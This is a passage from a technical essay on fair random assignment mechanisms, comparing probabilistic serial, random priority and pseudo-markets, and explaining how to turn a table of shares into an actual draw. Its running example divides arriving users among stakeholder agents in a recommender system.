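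Other rankings can allow more than one efficient and envy-free table. Suppose A ranks the users as H does (u1, u2, u3), and L ranks them u2, u3, u1. Both of the following tables, from an example by Hashimoto and colleagues, are then efficient and envy-free.

| Table | H and A, each | L |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 of u1, 1/6 of u2, 1/3 of u3 | 2/3 of u2, 1/3 of u3 |
| Alternative | 1/2 of u1, 1/3 of u2, 1/6 of u3 | 1/3 of u2, 2/3 of u3 |

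Bogomolnaia and Heo (2012), in *Probabilistic assignment of objects*, exclude the alternative with a condition called bounded invariance. If an agent changes its ranking only below some object, nobody's share of that object, or of any object the agent ranks above it, may change. Suppose L changes its ranking to u2, u1, u3, moving u1 up to second place. H, A and L now have the same two best users, so each must have a total of 2/3 for that pair, and efficiency requires L's 2/3 to consist entirely of u2. L changed its ranking only below u2, so bounded invariance requires its share of u2 to have been 2/3 before the change too. A rule that uses the alternative table for the original rankings and the probabilistic serial table for all others is efficient and envy-free, but it halves L's share of its favourite user because of how L orders the other two.

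The probabilistic serial mechanism is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions, and all three are needed. Dropping efficiency would also admit the equal split, and dropping envy-freeness would admit a fixed order of priority. Heo and Yılmaz (2015) extend this result and the one based on ordinal fairness to rankings with ties.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that a weaker form of invariance is enough, in which only the share of the agent that changes its ranking must stay the same. This version follows from strategy-proofness. If two rankings agree down to the k-th place, an agent with either ranking must not be able to raise its chance of getting one of its k best objects by reporting the other, so the two chances must be equal. Bounded invariance itself also fixes the other agents' shares, which strategy-proofness doesn't, so Sreedurga, Narahari and colleagues (2025) are not quite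 right to describe it as a weaker notion of strategy-proofness in *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules*.

Invariance is also useful because school systems and universities often limit how many choices applicants can list. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that under an invariant rule, shortening a list leaves the applicant's chances of the remaining entries unchanged. Similarly, a stakeholder agent that ranks only its fifty best users out of a thousand gets the same shares of those fifty as it would with a full ranking. Most rules in the literature satisfy the weaker form of invariance, including random priority, which can fail to be envy-free. Invariance therefore does little to distinguish the probabilistic serial mechanism from the best-known alternatives, which differ from it mainly in efficiency and envy-freeness.

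### What an envy-free agent can still lack

Envy-freeness compares an agent's row with other agents' rows but sets no minimum on what the row is worth. Suppose every user who arrives today makes only small loans, and the compatibility scores for L are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. L might get its best user for certain and still gain almost nothing. The equal-split bound doesn't help, because it guarantees L a chance of its k best users, however poor they are. Popular objects cause a similar problem. If a hundred agents have the same ranking, envy-freeness forces the equal split, and each agent has a 1% chance of the user they all rank first.

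Basteck proves that for any number of agents from four up, there are rankings where, whichever envy-free table is used, some group of agents could do better by taking an equal share of every object and trading only among themselves. The next table shows the smallest case, with one such trade worked out for agents 1, 2 and 3. It gives each agent's chances of getting their best object, one of their two best and one of their three best.

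| Agent | Ranking | Chances under probabilistic serial | Shares of a, b, c, d if 1, 2 and 3 trade alone | Chances after that trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c, d | 56%, 56%, 81% | 0%, 58%, 25%, 17% | 58%, 58%, 83% |
| 2 | a, c, b, d | 33%, 81%, 81% | 35%, 0%, 50%, 15% | 35%, 85%, 85% |
| 3 | a, b, d, c | 33%, 56%, 100% | 40%, 17%, 0%, 43% | 40%, 57%, 100% |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | 33%, 56%, 81% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 75% |

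Agents 1, 2 and 3 all gain from the private trade, in which agent 1 gives agents 2 and 3 its quarter of a, which it has no use for, in exchange for objects it prefers. An envy-free table has to split that quarter equally among agents 2, 3 and 4, because all three rank a first. Agent 4 then benefits from the differences in the other agents' preferences, although its own ranking matches the general order of popularity. Basteck calls this accommodating "expensive tastes".

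This objection is more serious if the agents have a prior right to equal shares that they could take away and trade. Residents who jointly own a building might have that right, but stakeholder agents don't, because the operator grants their decision rights and can refuse to let a group withdraw with its portion. The objection therefore seems weaker for stakeholder agents.

### Do valuations have to be shared?

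Aird and colleagues set envy-freeness aside for a different reason. Commenting on earlier work that limits envy between a platform's users, they write that the concept is "only applicable when valuations are shared", which a personalised system can't guarantee. They add that a user with unique tastes could receive poor recommendations and still not prefer anyone else's list, and that envy-freeness can't compare users who get different types of benefit.

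The claim about shared valuations is wrong as a statement about the definition. T(i, j, k) uses only i's ranking, and the proof for the probabilistic serial mechanism never compares one agent's ranking with another's. Shared valuations are the least interesting case, because agents with the same strict ranking must all get the same row. According to Basteck, the economist Jan Tinbergen credited the criterion to his teacher, the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, who formulated it in 1925 while the two were discussing whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Envy-freeness avoids that comparison because each person judges all the shares by their own preferences.

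*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) proposes envy-freeness as a fairness test for personalised systems. It considers two common alternatives. Giving all users the same distribution of items conflicts with personalisation, and giving all users the same utility lowers utility whenever some users could be served better than others. Envy-freeness is compatible with giving every user their favourite items.

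The point about unique tastes is correct, but it concerns how much an agent gets, not whether the criterion applies. It is also less of a worry when agents share out users by eating, because an agent with unusual tastes has little competition for its favourites. That is why L gets a 3/4 share of u2 while H and A split u1. Such an agent can still do badly if none of the arriving users suits it, but no way of dividing those users can change that.

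Envy-freeness requires a common pool of objects that every party can rank. H, A and L have one because each can rank the same arriving users. A lender and a borrower don't, because they receive different types of benefit. The lender gets a list of loans and the borrower gets money, so it makes little sense to ask whether the borrower would prefer the lender's list. An envy-free division of decision rights among stakeholder agents therefore doesn't show whether the system treats lenders fairly compared with borrowers.

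## Efficiency, and the rules that compete

Envy-freeness alone doesn't justify the probabilistic serial mechanism, because the equal split is envy-free too. The equal split is still wasteful, since H and A would both gain by exchanging some of their shares. Economists define this kind of waste in several ways, and how well the mechanism compares with its rivals depends on the definition.

### Three standards of efficiency

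A lottery is efficient after the draw if, whatever the result, no reshuffling of the objects would help one agent without hurting another. Ordinal efficiency applies the same test to the table of shares, with agents judging their rows by stochastic dominance. Efficiency in expected utility also applies it to the table, but agents judge their rows by expected utility, which requires numerical utilities as well as rankings.

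Efficiency in expected utility implies ordinal efficiency, because a table that stochastically dominates another gives every agent at least as much expected utility and some agent more. Ordinal efficiency implies efficiency after the draw. Suppose a result comes up with probability 1/10, and a swap would make some agents better off and none worse off. Replacing that result with the improved one would give those agents better objects with probability 1/10, so the original table was not ordinally efficient.

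Neither implication holds in reverse. When all agents have the same ranking, every table is ordinally efficient, because an agent can raise its chance of getting one of the k best objects only by lowering another's. Yet in the three-job example from Hylland and Zeckhauser, all three people preferred another arrangement to equal thirds. *A New Ex-Ante Efficiency Criterion and Implications for the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism* (Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız, 2016) cites McLennan's theorem that a table is ordinally efficient if and only if it maximises total expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits the rankings, which may not be the agents' actual utilities.

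Bogomolnaia and Moulin found a test for ordinal efficiency. In their test, an arrow goes from object y to object x whenever some agent has a positive share of y and prefers x to y. If the arrows form a loop, the agents along it can all gain by trading equal shares. Otherwise, the table is ordinally efficient. In the equal split, A has some of u2 and prefers u3, while H has some of u3 and prefers u2, so the arrows between u2 and u3 form a loop.

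Che and Kojima (2010) explain in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms* why eating never creates a loop. An agent eats y only after everything it prefers to y has run out. Every arrow therefore leads to an object that ran out earlier, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. The argument doesn't require agents to eat at equal speeds.

Two lotteries with the same table of shares can differ in whether they are efficient after the draw. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, give an example in which agents 1 and 2 rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c. Agents 1 and 4 each have half of a and half of c, and agents 2 and 3 each have half of b and half of d. A coin toss between the assignments a, b, d, c and c, d, b, a (listed for agents 1 to 4) produces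 these shares, and both assignments are efficient. A toss between a, d, b, c and c, b, d, a produces the same shares, but agents 2 and 4 would want to swap after either result. If a table is ordinally efficient, every lottery that produces it is efficient after the draw.

### Random priority

Random priority, also known as random serial dictatorship, is the main alternative to the probabilistic serial mechanism that uses only the agents' rankings of the objects. It puts the agents in a random order, with all orders equally likely (six for three agents), and each agent in turn takes the remaining object it ranks highest.

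| Order | H gets | A gets | L gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, A, L | u1 | u3 | u2 |
| H, L, A | u1 | u3 | u2 |
| A, H, L | u2 | u1 | u3 |
| A, L, H | u3 | u1 | u2 |
| L, H, A | u1 | u3 | u2 |
| L, A, H | u3 | u1 | u2 |

Counting the results gives H the shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), A (1/2, 0, 1/2) and L (0, 5/6, 1/6). A's row is the same as under the probabilistic serial mechanism. L does better, with 5/6 of u2 instead of 3/4, and H does correspondingly worse. Neither table dominates the other, and both are ordinally efficient. (With three agents or fewer, efficiency after the draw is enough to guarantee ordinal efficiency.)

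H may now envy L. If H values the users at 1, 0.9 and 0, its own row is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.65 to it, and L's row is worth 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. H envies L whenever it values u2 at more than three quarters of u1. Under random priority, H gets u2 only if A picks first and H picks before L. Under eating, H and L share the rest of u2 at equal speed once u1 has run out. Random priority still satisfies weak envy-freeness, since H prefers its own row if it values u2 at less than three quarters of u1.

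Random priority is also simple, agents can't gain by misreporting their rankings, and anyone can watch the lottery that decides the order. Che and Kojima think this transparency matters to participants who might otherwise suspect hidden favouritism. Universities commonly use random priority to assign housing.

Random serial dictatorship can be ordinally inefficient with four agents. Bogomolnaia and Moulin found the example, and Manea (2009) simplified it in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*. Two agents rank the objects in the order a, b, c, d, and the other two rank them b, a, c, d.

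| Agents | Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, each | Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First pair, each | Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second pair, each | Random priority | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second pair, each | Probabilistic serial | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All four agents do better under the probabilistic serial mechanism, whatever their utilities. Under random priority, the first two agents to pick belong to the same pair one time in three, and the second then takes the other pair's favourite. The agents can't fix this by trading after the draw. An agent from the first pair who holds b would rather have a, but its partner holds a and also likes it best. The agents who would trade hold a and b in different draws, so they can gain only by trading chances before the draw.

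Such waste is common. Manea proved that as the numbers of agents and objects grow together, the fraction of ranking profiles for which random priority is ordinally efficient falls to zero. The result holds even if some objects are more popular than others, as long as the ratio of any two objects' popularity stays within a fixed bound. It doesn't measure how much the agents lose. On school placement data from New York City, Parag Pathak found that about 50% of students had a better lottery under the probabilistic serial mechanism and about 6% under random priority. The other students' two lotteries could not be ranked by stochastic dominance. Che and Kojima report that the difference in Pathak's data was small.

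### How many agents get something

Efficiency doesn't guarantee that a rule fills as many places as it could. Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer place a to place b, but Ann accepts only a. A planner who wants to fill both places must give a to Ann and b to Bob, which is unfair to Bob and rewards him for pretending to refuse b. Under the probabilistic serial mechanism, each gets half of a, and Bob then eats half of b, so the expected number of assignments is 1.5 out of a possible 2.

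Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in *Size versus fairness in the assignment problem* (2015) that this is the worst case when at most two assignments are possible. The guarantee falls to 70.8% for four possible assignments and 66.2% for ten, and approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, as the number grows.

The worst case has m agents and m objects. All agents rank the objects in the same order, but one accepts only the best object, the next accepts the best two, and so on up to the last, who accepts all of them. All m agents eat the best object, which lasts 1/m. One agent then drops out, the second object lasts 1/(m − 1), and so on. When k objects are left, the elapsed time is 1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/(k + 1), which is close to ln(m/k) when m and k are large. The elapsed time reaches 1 when k is about m/e, so about 1/e of the objects go to nobody.

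No envy-free rule has a better guarantee. Random priority has the same guarantee when two or three assignments are possible and a lower one when four or more are, though it also approaches 63.2%. These are worst cases, and for particular rankings either rule may assign more objects than the other. For stakeholder agents, an unassigned object is a user whose list no agent reorders. An operator may not mind, because the user still gets the recommender's own list. This measure therefore matters more for school seats than for decision rights.

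### When there are many copies

The two rules give nearly the same shares when each kind of object comes in many copies. Che and Kojima proved that, with the number of kinds fixed, the difference between the shares shrinks to zero as the number of copies of each kind grows without limit.

Their proof treats random priority as a process in which each agent draws a number between 0 and 1, arrives at that time, and claims its best remaining object. An agent receives an object if it arrives after everything it ranks higher has gone and before that object runs out, so its share is the average length of that interval. Under eating, an agent's share of an object is also the length of an interval, the time it spends eating that object. But under eating the objects run out at fixed times that are the same for everyone, while under random arrivals they run out at random times. In the four-agent example,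 a sometimes runs out before b and sometimes after, which produces the loop. With many agents, the arrivals spread almost evenly over time, and each object runs out at nearly the same time in every draw.

A version of the four-agent example shows how fast this happens. It has q copies each of two objects, a and b, and 4q agents who accept either object, half preferring a and half preferring b. Under random priority, the first 2q arrivals take everything. If exactly q of them prefer a, they all get their favourite. Otherwise, one object runs out early, and the surplus agents who prefer it have to take the other. The surplus grows only like the square root of q, so its share of the total shrinks. An agent's chance of getting its less preferred object is 1/12, or 8.3%, with one copy of each, 6.4% with two, and about 1% with a hundred. Under the probabilistic serial mechanism, the chance is zero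 for every q.

*Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* extends the efficiency half of this result from random priority to uniform lotteries over any efficient deterministic rules. Manea's result doesn't contradict Che and Kojima's, because he asks whether random priority wastes anything at all, while they measure how far apart the rules are. Even with many copies, some waste usually remains. One of Manea's models has m kinds of object in equal supply, each s times as popular as the next. In large problems, random priority is almost surely inefficient if s is at most m − 2 and almost surely efficient if s is above m − 1. With ten kinds, the condition for almost sure efficiency is that each is more than nine times as popular as the next.

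Convergence requires many copies compared with the number of kinds. School seats usually meet this condition, but with only three stakeholder agents, arrival times can't average out. If an operator ran random priority afresh for every batch of users like u1, u2 and u3, the luck would even out over batches, but L would still get 5/6 of the users like u2, and H would still have reason to envy L.

### The pseudo-market

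Both ranking rules ignore how strongly agents prefer one object to another. Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market uses this information. Each agent reports a utility for every object and receives a budget of tokens that have no value outside the market. Each object has a price per unit of probability, so at a price of 2 tokens, a 0.4 chance costs 0.8 tokens. The mechanism buys each agent the lottery with the highest expected utility that the agent can afford, choosing the cheapest if several tie. It adjusts prices until the agents together demand exactly what is available. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist and that at least one of them can be zero, so every agent can bring its total probability to 1 with a free object.

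With equal budgets, the outcome is envy-free in expected utility, because each agent could have afforded any other agent's row and chose its own. It is also efficient. If another table were better for one agent and no worse for the rest, the agent that gains could not have afforded its new row, or it would have bought it. No other agent's new row could be cheaper than its old one, since each agent already had the cheapest of its best affordable lotteries. The new rows would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because every table allocates each object exactly once, so the total cost is always the sum of the prices.

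In an example with three agents and three objects, a, b and c, two agents value the objects at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the third values them at 1, 0.2 and 0. All three rank the objects the same way, so the probabilistic serial mechanism and random priority both give each agent a one-third chance of each object, worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 to the three agents. The pseudo-market gives each agent one token and prices the objects at 5/3, 4/3 and 0.

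| Agent | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two, each | 1/5 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.6 |

A token buys 3/5 of a or 3/4 of b. The first two agents value a at 1 and b at 0.8, so they get 0.6 per token from either object and are willing to buy any mixture. The third agent would get only 0.15 per token from b, so it spends everything on a.

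The third agent gets the whole gain over equal thirds, and the other two get none of it. Another table gives the third agent half of a and half of c, and each of the others (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), for utilities of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.5. It is also efficient and envy-free, and all three agents would prefer it to equal thirds. The market's prices therefore determine how the gain is divided, and equal budgets don't imply equal gains.

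The market doesn't compare utilities between agents. Doubling all of one agent's scores, or adding a constant to them, leaves its best purchase unchanged. This suits stakeholder agents, whose scores may not be comparable. An operator can give larger budgets to agents with stronger claims. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) extends the market to cases such as school choice, where agents with different priorities for an object face different prices for it.

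The main difficulty is finding the prices. Hylland and Zeckhauser point out that raising the price of whatever is in excess demand may not work, because a higher price can increase demand. They believed trial and error would always succeed, but computer scientists have since shown that the general problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known fast method. According to *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, finding any table that is both envy-free and efficient in expected utility is also PPAD-hard.

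*Tight Efficiency Bounds* also bounds how much agents can lose by using rankings instead of utilities. With n agents, no table can give every agent more than ln n + 1 times its expected utility under the probabilistic serial mechanism. This factor is about 2.1 for three agents and 7.9 for a thousand. Earlier work had found cases in which the loss grows in proportion to ln n, so the bound is tight up to a constant. In the example, a table can raise all three utilities by a factor of at most 1.125, to 0.675, 0.675 and 0.45. The mechanism does much worse with chores, where the factor can be as high as n/4.

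The paper offers a compromise between the ranking rules and the market. Its polynomial-time algorithm finds an envy-free table that is within a factor of about 1.44 of efficient for any number of agents. Like the market, the algorithm needs utilities.

Doğan and colleagues compare tables by the set of utilities for which each one maximises total utility. On this measure, another envy-free table can beat the probabilistic serial one. Suppose L ranks u1 last, below u3. The mechanism still gives H (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), A (1/2, 0, 1/2) and L (0, 3/4, 1/4). The alternative gives H (1/2, 1/2, 0), A (1/2, 0, 1/2) and L (0, 1/2, 1/2). In the probabilistic serial table, H and L both have shares of u2 and u3, so they could swap in either direction. The total is therefore at its maximum only if the gap in value between u2 and u3 is the same for both. In the alternative, H has no share of u3 to give away,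 so the total can also be at its maximum when the gap is larger for H than for L.

More generally, an ordinally efficient table does better on this test than another if it has zeros wherever the other does and at least one more zero. Random priority never does better than the probabilistic serial mechanism, because random priority gives some probability to every efficient result. However, the test favours tables with little randomness. It ranks fully deterministic tables highest, and these are generally unfair.

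### Judging lotteries by which one wins

*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) uses pairwise comparison, an alternative to expected utility and stochastic dominance. An agent prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better object when it draws once from each, independently. Like stochastic dominance, this requires only a ranking of the objects, but it can compare any two lotteries, which stochastic dominance cannot. Whenever stochastic dominance ranks two lotteries, pairwise comparison ranks them the same way.

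The probabilistic serial mechanism can be inefficient by this standard, even if the competing table must be better for every agent. Becker and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work in which agents 1, 2 and 3 rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d, and agent 4 ranks them b, a, c, d.

| Agents | Table | a | b | c | d | Chance of the better object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, each | Probabilistic serial | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 36.5% |
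| 1, 2 and 3, each | Alternative | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 36.8% |
| 4 | Probabilistic serial | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 28.1% |
| 4 | Alternative | 0 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 31.3% |

The last column compares the two tables for the same agent, and in the remaining cases both draws give the same object. All four agents narrowly prefer the alternative. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two tables, because in the alternative agents 1 to 3 have a lower chance of getting one of their two best objects but also a lower chance of getting their worst. The mechanism is therefore still ordinally efficient. Expected utility partly supports the complaint. If the objects are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, agents 1 to 3 do equally well under both tables, and agent 4's expected utility rises from 1.75 to 1.875 in the alternative.

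Becker and colleagues cite simulations by P. Morawski in which the mechanism was inefficient in this sense for more than a quarter of ranking profiles with four agents and more than 90% with seven. With five agents, the margin between the two chances could already exceed a third. Random priority failed more often and by wider margins, and it can also create envy under pairwise comparison, though the margin is only 1/1764 in the paper's seven-agent example.

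Becker and colleagues propose a pseudo-market in which agents with equal budgets buy the best lottery they can afford according to pairwise comparison. They prove that market-clearing prices always exist and that the resulting table is envy-free by the same standard, using Hylland and Zeckhauser's argument about affordable rows, which doesn't depend on expected utility. They also prove that the table is efficient under a further condition, which always holds when each agent's preferences over the objects themselves form an ordinary ranking, with or without ties. The paper gives an example with three agents where this condition fails and no table is both efficient and envy-free. The closest competitor is the popular random assignment, a table that no other table would beat in an expected majority vote. It is always efficient under pairwise comparison but can create envy.

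Becker and colleagues apply their rule to the rankings of H, A and L. With one token each, the prices of u1, u2 and u3 are 2, 1 and 0. (The paper uses budgets of 1/3, which divides every price by three.)

A's row is (1/2, 0, 1/2) under all three rules, but the rows of H and L differ.

| Agent | Probabilistic serial | Random priority | Pairwise-comparison market |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
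| L | (0, 3/4, 1/4) | (0, 5/6, 1/6) | (0, 1, 0) |

L buys u2, and H and A toss a coin for u1, which gives H an even chance of u1 or u3. H could instead have used its token to buy u2 for certain. Pairwise comparison treats these two options as equal, because each gives H the better user half the time. By this standard, H has no reason to envy L.

But if H values the users at 1, 0.9 and 0, its own row is worth 0.5 to it and L's row is worth 0.9, a much wider gap than under random priority. H's row is also stochastically dominated by the one it gets from the probabilistic serial mechanism, so H is worse off whatever its utilities are. Pairwise comparison counts only which object is better, not by how much, so it ignores the near tie between u1 and u2. With four or more objects, it can also lead an agent to prefer lottery X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

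These drawbacks are serious for stakeholder agents, because their compatibility scores show how far apart two users are. The original pseudo-market makes better use of those scores where they are meaningful. Where only the order of the scores is reliable, the probabilistic serial mechanism rules out envy for every set of utilities, while the new rule rules it out only for agents that judge lotteries by pairwise comparison.

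## From shares to an actual draw

The probabilistic serial table gives H a 1/4 share of u2, but H can't influence a quarter of a list. The operator needs a lottery that assigns whole users and gives each agent the probabilities in its row. Several lotteries can match the same table, and some treat the agents much less fairly than others.

### One draw for all agents

The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which Garrett Birkhoff published in 1946 and John von Neumann in 1953, guarantees that such a lottery exists. It shows that any square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of complete assignments, which are tables of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and column. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the operator can use them as probabilities.

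To find the weights, choose a complete assignment that gives each agent a user it has a positive share of. The assignment's weight is the smallest of those shares. Subtract that weight from each of them, and repeat with the remaining shares.

| Step | Assignment | Shares it uses | Weight | Shares left for H, A and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H u1, A u3, L u2 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2 | (0, 1/4, 1/4), (1/2, 0, 0), (0, 1/4, 1/4) |
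| 2 | H u2, A u1, L u3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | (0, 0, 1/4), (1/4, 0, 0), (0, 1/4, 0) |
| 3 | H u3, A u1, L u2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 | None |

Two coin tosses are enough to run this lottery. H and A toss for u1. If H wins, A gets u3 and L gets u2. If A wins, H and L toss for u2, and the loser gets u3.

The procedure never gets stuck. After each step, every row and column still adds up to the same amount, r. Any k agents together have k × r left, and no user has more than r left, so these agents must have shares in at least k users. By Hall's theorem, a complete assignment then exists. Each step empties at least one cell and the last step empties n, so a table for n agents needs at most n² − n + 1 assignments.

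For a thousand agents, that limit is 999,001. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to make the draw without listing the assignments. In the example, H and A both have shares of u1 and u3. If H gives A some of its u3 in return for the same amount of u1, all row and column totals stay the same. They can trade 1/4 in this direction before H runs out of u3, or 1/2 in the opposite direction before H runs out of u1. The algorithm picks the 1/4 trade with probability 2/3 and the 1/2 trade with probability 1/3, so the average result equals the original table. Either trade turns at least one fraction into a 0 or a 1, and the algorithm repeats this step until no fractions are left.

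### Drawing separately for each user

A simpler method is to run an independent lottery for each user, using the chances in that user's column. At least one recommender system has done this. The shares stay the same, but an agent may get several users or none.

| Agent | Gets nobody | Gets one user | Gets two | Gets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 9/32 | 15/32 | 7/32 | 1/32 |
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
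| L | 3/16 | 5/8 | 3/16 | 0 |

H loses all three lotteries and gets nobody with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32. Each agent gets exactly one user only 5/16 of the time.

If an agent's values for its users add up, its expected utility is the same in a joint draw and in separate draws. Otherwise, separate draws can break the guarantee against envy. Suppose H values u1 at 1, u2 at 0.9 and the third user at 0, and gains nothing from a second user. Its chance of getting u1 or u2 is 3/4 in the joint draw but 5/8 in separate draws, because H sometimes gets both. L's chance of getting at least one of them is still 3/4. H now values its own lottery at about 0.61 and L's at 0.675, so it envies L.

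The difference matters most for small batches. If 600 users arrive and each of the three agents has a one-third share of every user, separate draws give each agent 200 users on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. With six users, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.2.

### Quotas that a draw can meet

An operator may want to limit the outcome of the draw as well as the shares. For example, H's expected total may be two new lenders, but the draw could give it four. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) work out which quotas a lottery can always meet exactly in the published version of their paper. A quota is a whole-number minimum or maximum on the total of some set of cells in the table. The set can be a row (how many users an agent gets), a column (how many agents get a user), part of a row (how many new lenders H gets) or several columns together.

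A family of sets is a hierarchy if any two of them either don't overlap or are nested. Budish and colleagues show that if the operator can sort all the quotas into two hierarchies, any table that meets the quotas on average can be produced by a lottery that meets them in every result. In each result, the total for each set is its expected total, rounded up or down to a whole number. Usually one hierarchy contains the rows and parts of rows, and the other contains the columns and groups of columns. A rule that only one user from each household may receive a reordered list fits easily, because each household's set is a group of whole columns.

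Conversely, they prove that if every row and every column has a quota, and the quotas don't fit into two hierarchies, then for some quota sizes there is a table of shares that meets the quotas on average but that no lottery can carry out. The usual cause is overlapping categories. Suppose u1 and u2 live in the same country, u2 and u3 joined in the same year, and u1 and u3 speak the same language. The operator allows H at most one user from each of these pairs. If H has a 1/2 share of each of the three users, each pair adds up to 1, so all three quotas hold on average. But any result that meets all three quotas gives H at most one user, so no lottery over such results can give H shares that add up to 1.5.

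The 2010 version traces such failures to loops with an odd number of quotas. Each pair's expected total is at its limit, so every result would have to give H exactly one user from each pair. H would then have to get every other user around the loop, which is impossible with three users. Aziz and Brandl's vigilant eating rule can avoid this problem if the operator permits only tables that come from a lottery over acceptable results.

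Sometimes a small violation is acceptable. In an example from Budish and colleagues, a school admits at most 60 white students and at most 55 boys. The table gives it an expected 40.5 white boys, 14.5 black boys and 19.5 white girls, which exactly fills both quotas. The categories overlap, but a lottery can meet the quota for boys and also round each of the three groups up or down. The school may then get 41 white boys and 20 white girls, one more white student than the quota allows. If 60 is a strict limit, the planner can set the quota at 59.

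The theorem doesn't extend to matching three kinds of things at once. Suppose two students each need a school and an after-school programme, and each school and each programme has one place. Student 1 has a 1/2 chance of school 1 with programme 2 and a 1/2 chance of school 2 with programme 1. Student 2 has a 1/2 chance of school 1 with programme 1 and a 1/2 chance of school 2 with programme 2. The shares of each place add up to 1. But if student 1 gets school 1 and programme 2, student 2 must take school 2 and programme 1, a combination student 2 is supposed to have no chance of getting. The 2010 version proves that this can happen whenever each of the three sides has at least two members.

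### When agents can hold several users

Suppose six users arrive and H, A and L all rank them in the order 1 to 6. Each agent eats a third of every user, so its shares add up to 2. If the operator draws an agent separately for each user, there are 3⁶ = 729 equally likely results. Each agent gets nobody in 2⁶ = 64 of them, and in three results two agents get nobody. At least one agent therefore gets nobody in 3 × 64 − 3 = 189 results, or 7/27 of the time.

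A joint draw can give every agent exactly two users, but one agent might still get users 1 and 2 while another gets 5 and 6. Budish and colleagues prevent this with extra quotas on each agent's k best objects, for every k. Here each agent's shares of its three best users add up to 1, so in every result it gets exactly one of users 1 to 3 and one of users 4 to 6. More generally, if an agent's value for a set of objects is the sum of its values for each one, its utility in any two results differs by at most the gap between its values for the best and worst objects it has fractional shares of. The method works for any table of shares, including one from a pseudo-market.

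Those quotas limit how lucky or unlucky an agent can be, but they don't compare it with other agents. Envy-freeness up to one object does. Write B(i) for the set of objects agent i receives and v(i, S) for the value i puts on a set S, which is the sum of the values of the objects in it. A result is envy-free up to one object if, whenever i envies j, there is some object g in B(j) such that

v(i, B(i)) ≥ v(i, B(j) without g).

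In the six-user example, an agent with no users fails the test against an agent with two users if the first agent values both. An agent with users 5 and 6 fails against an agent with users 1 and 2 if the first agent values user 2 more than users 5 and 6 together. When every agent gets exactly one object, every result passes.

When agents take turns picking objects, the result is always envy-free up to one object. If the order is random, however, they may envy each other before the draw, as under random priority. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020), by Rupert Freeman, Nisarg Shah and Rohit Vaish, shows that a recursive version of the probabilistic serial mechanism is envy-free before the draw and envy-free up to one object after it. The agents eat for one unit of time, a Birkhoff–von Neumann draw then gives each of them one whole object, and they repeat this with the remaining objects.

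This changes the shares and can make them inefficient. Suppose agent 1 ranks four objects a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, d. The ordinary mechanism gives all of b to agent 1 and all of c to agent 2. In the recursive version, agent 1 may draw a and agent 2 may draw c in the first round, and then they compete for b. Overall, agent 2 gets a 1/4 share of b and agent 1 gets a 1/4 share of c, and both would prefer to trade these shares.

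*Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* (Aziz, 2020) showed that the original shares work too. In its method, the agents finish eating before any draw takes place. Each agent is then split into representatives, one for each unit of time, who hold what the agent ate during that unit. If the number of objects isn't a multiple of the number of agents, worthless dummy objects are added until it is. The table of representatives and objects is then square, so a Birkhoff–von Neumann draw can give each representative exactly one object. In the example with four objects, agent 1 gets a and b while agent 2 gets c and d, or agent 1 gets b and d while agent 2 gets a and c, each with probability 1/2.

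Every result is envy-free up to one object because agents eat their best objects first. H ranks the object it gets for its first unit of time at least as high as the one L gets for its second unit, H's second object at least as high as L's third, and so on. H therefore does not envy L once L's first object is removed. The argument uses only rankings, so it holds for all additive utilities consistent with them. It also applies to the recursive version.

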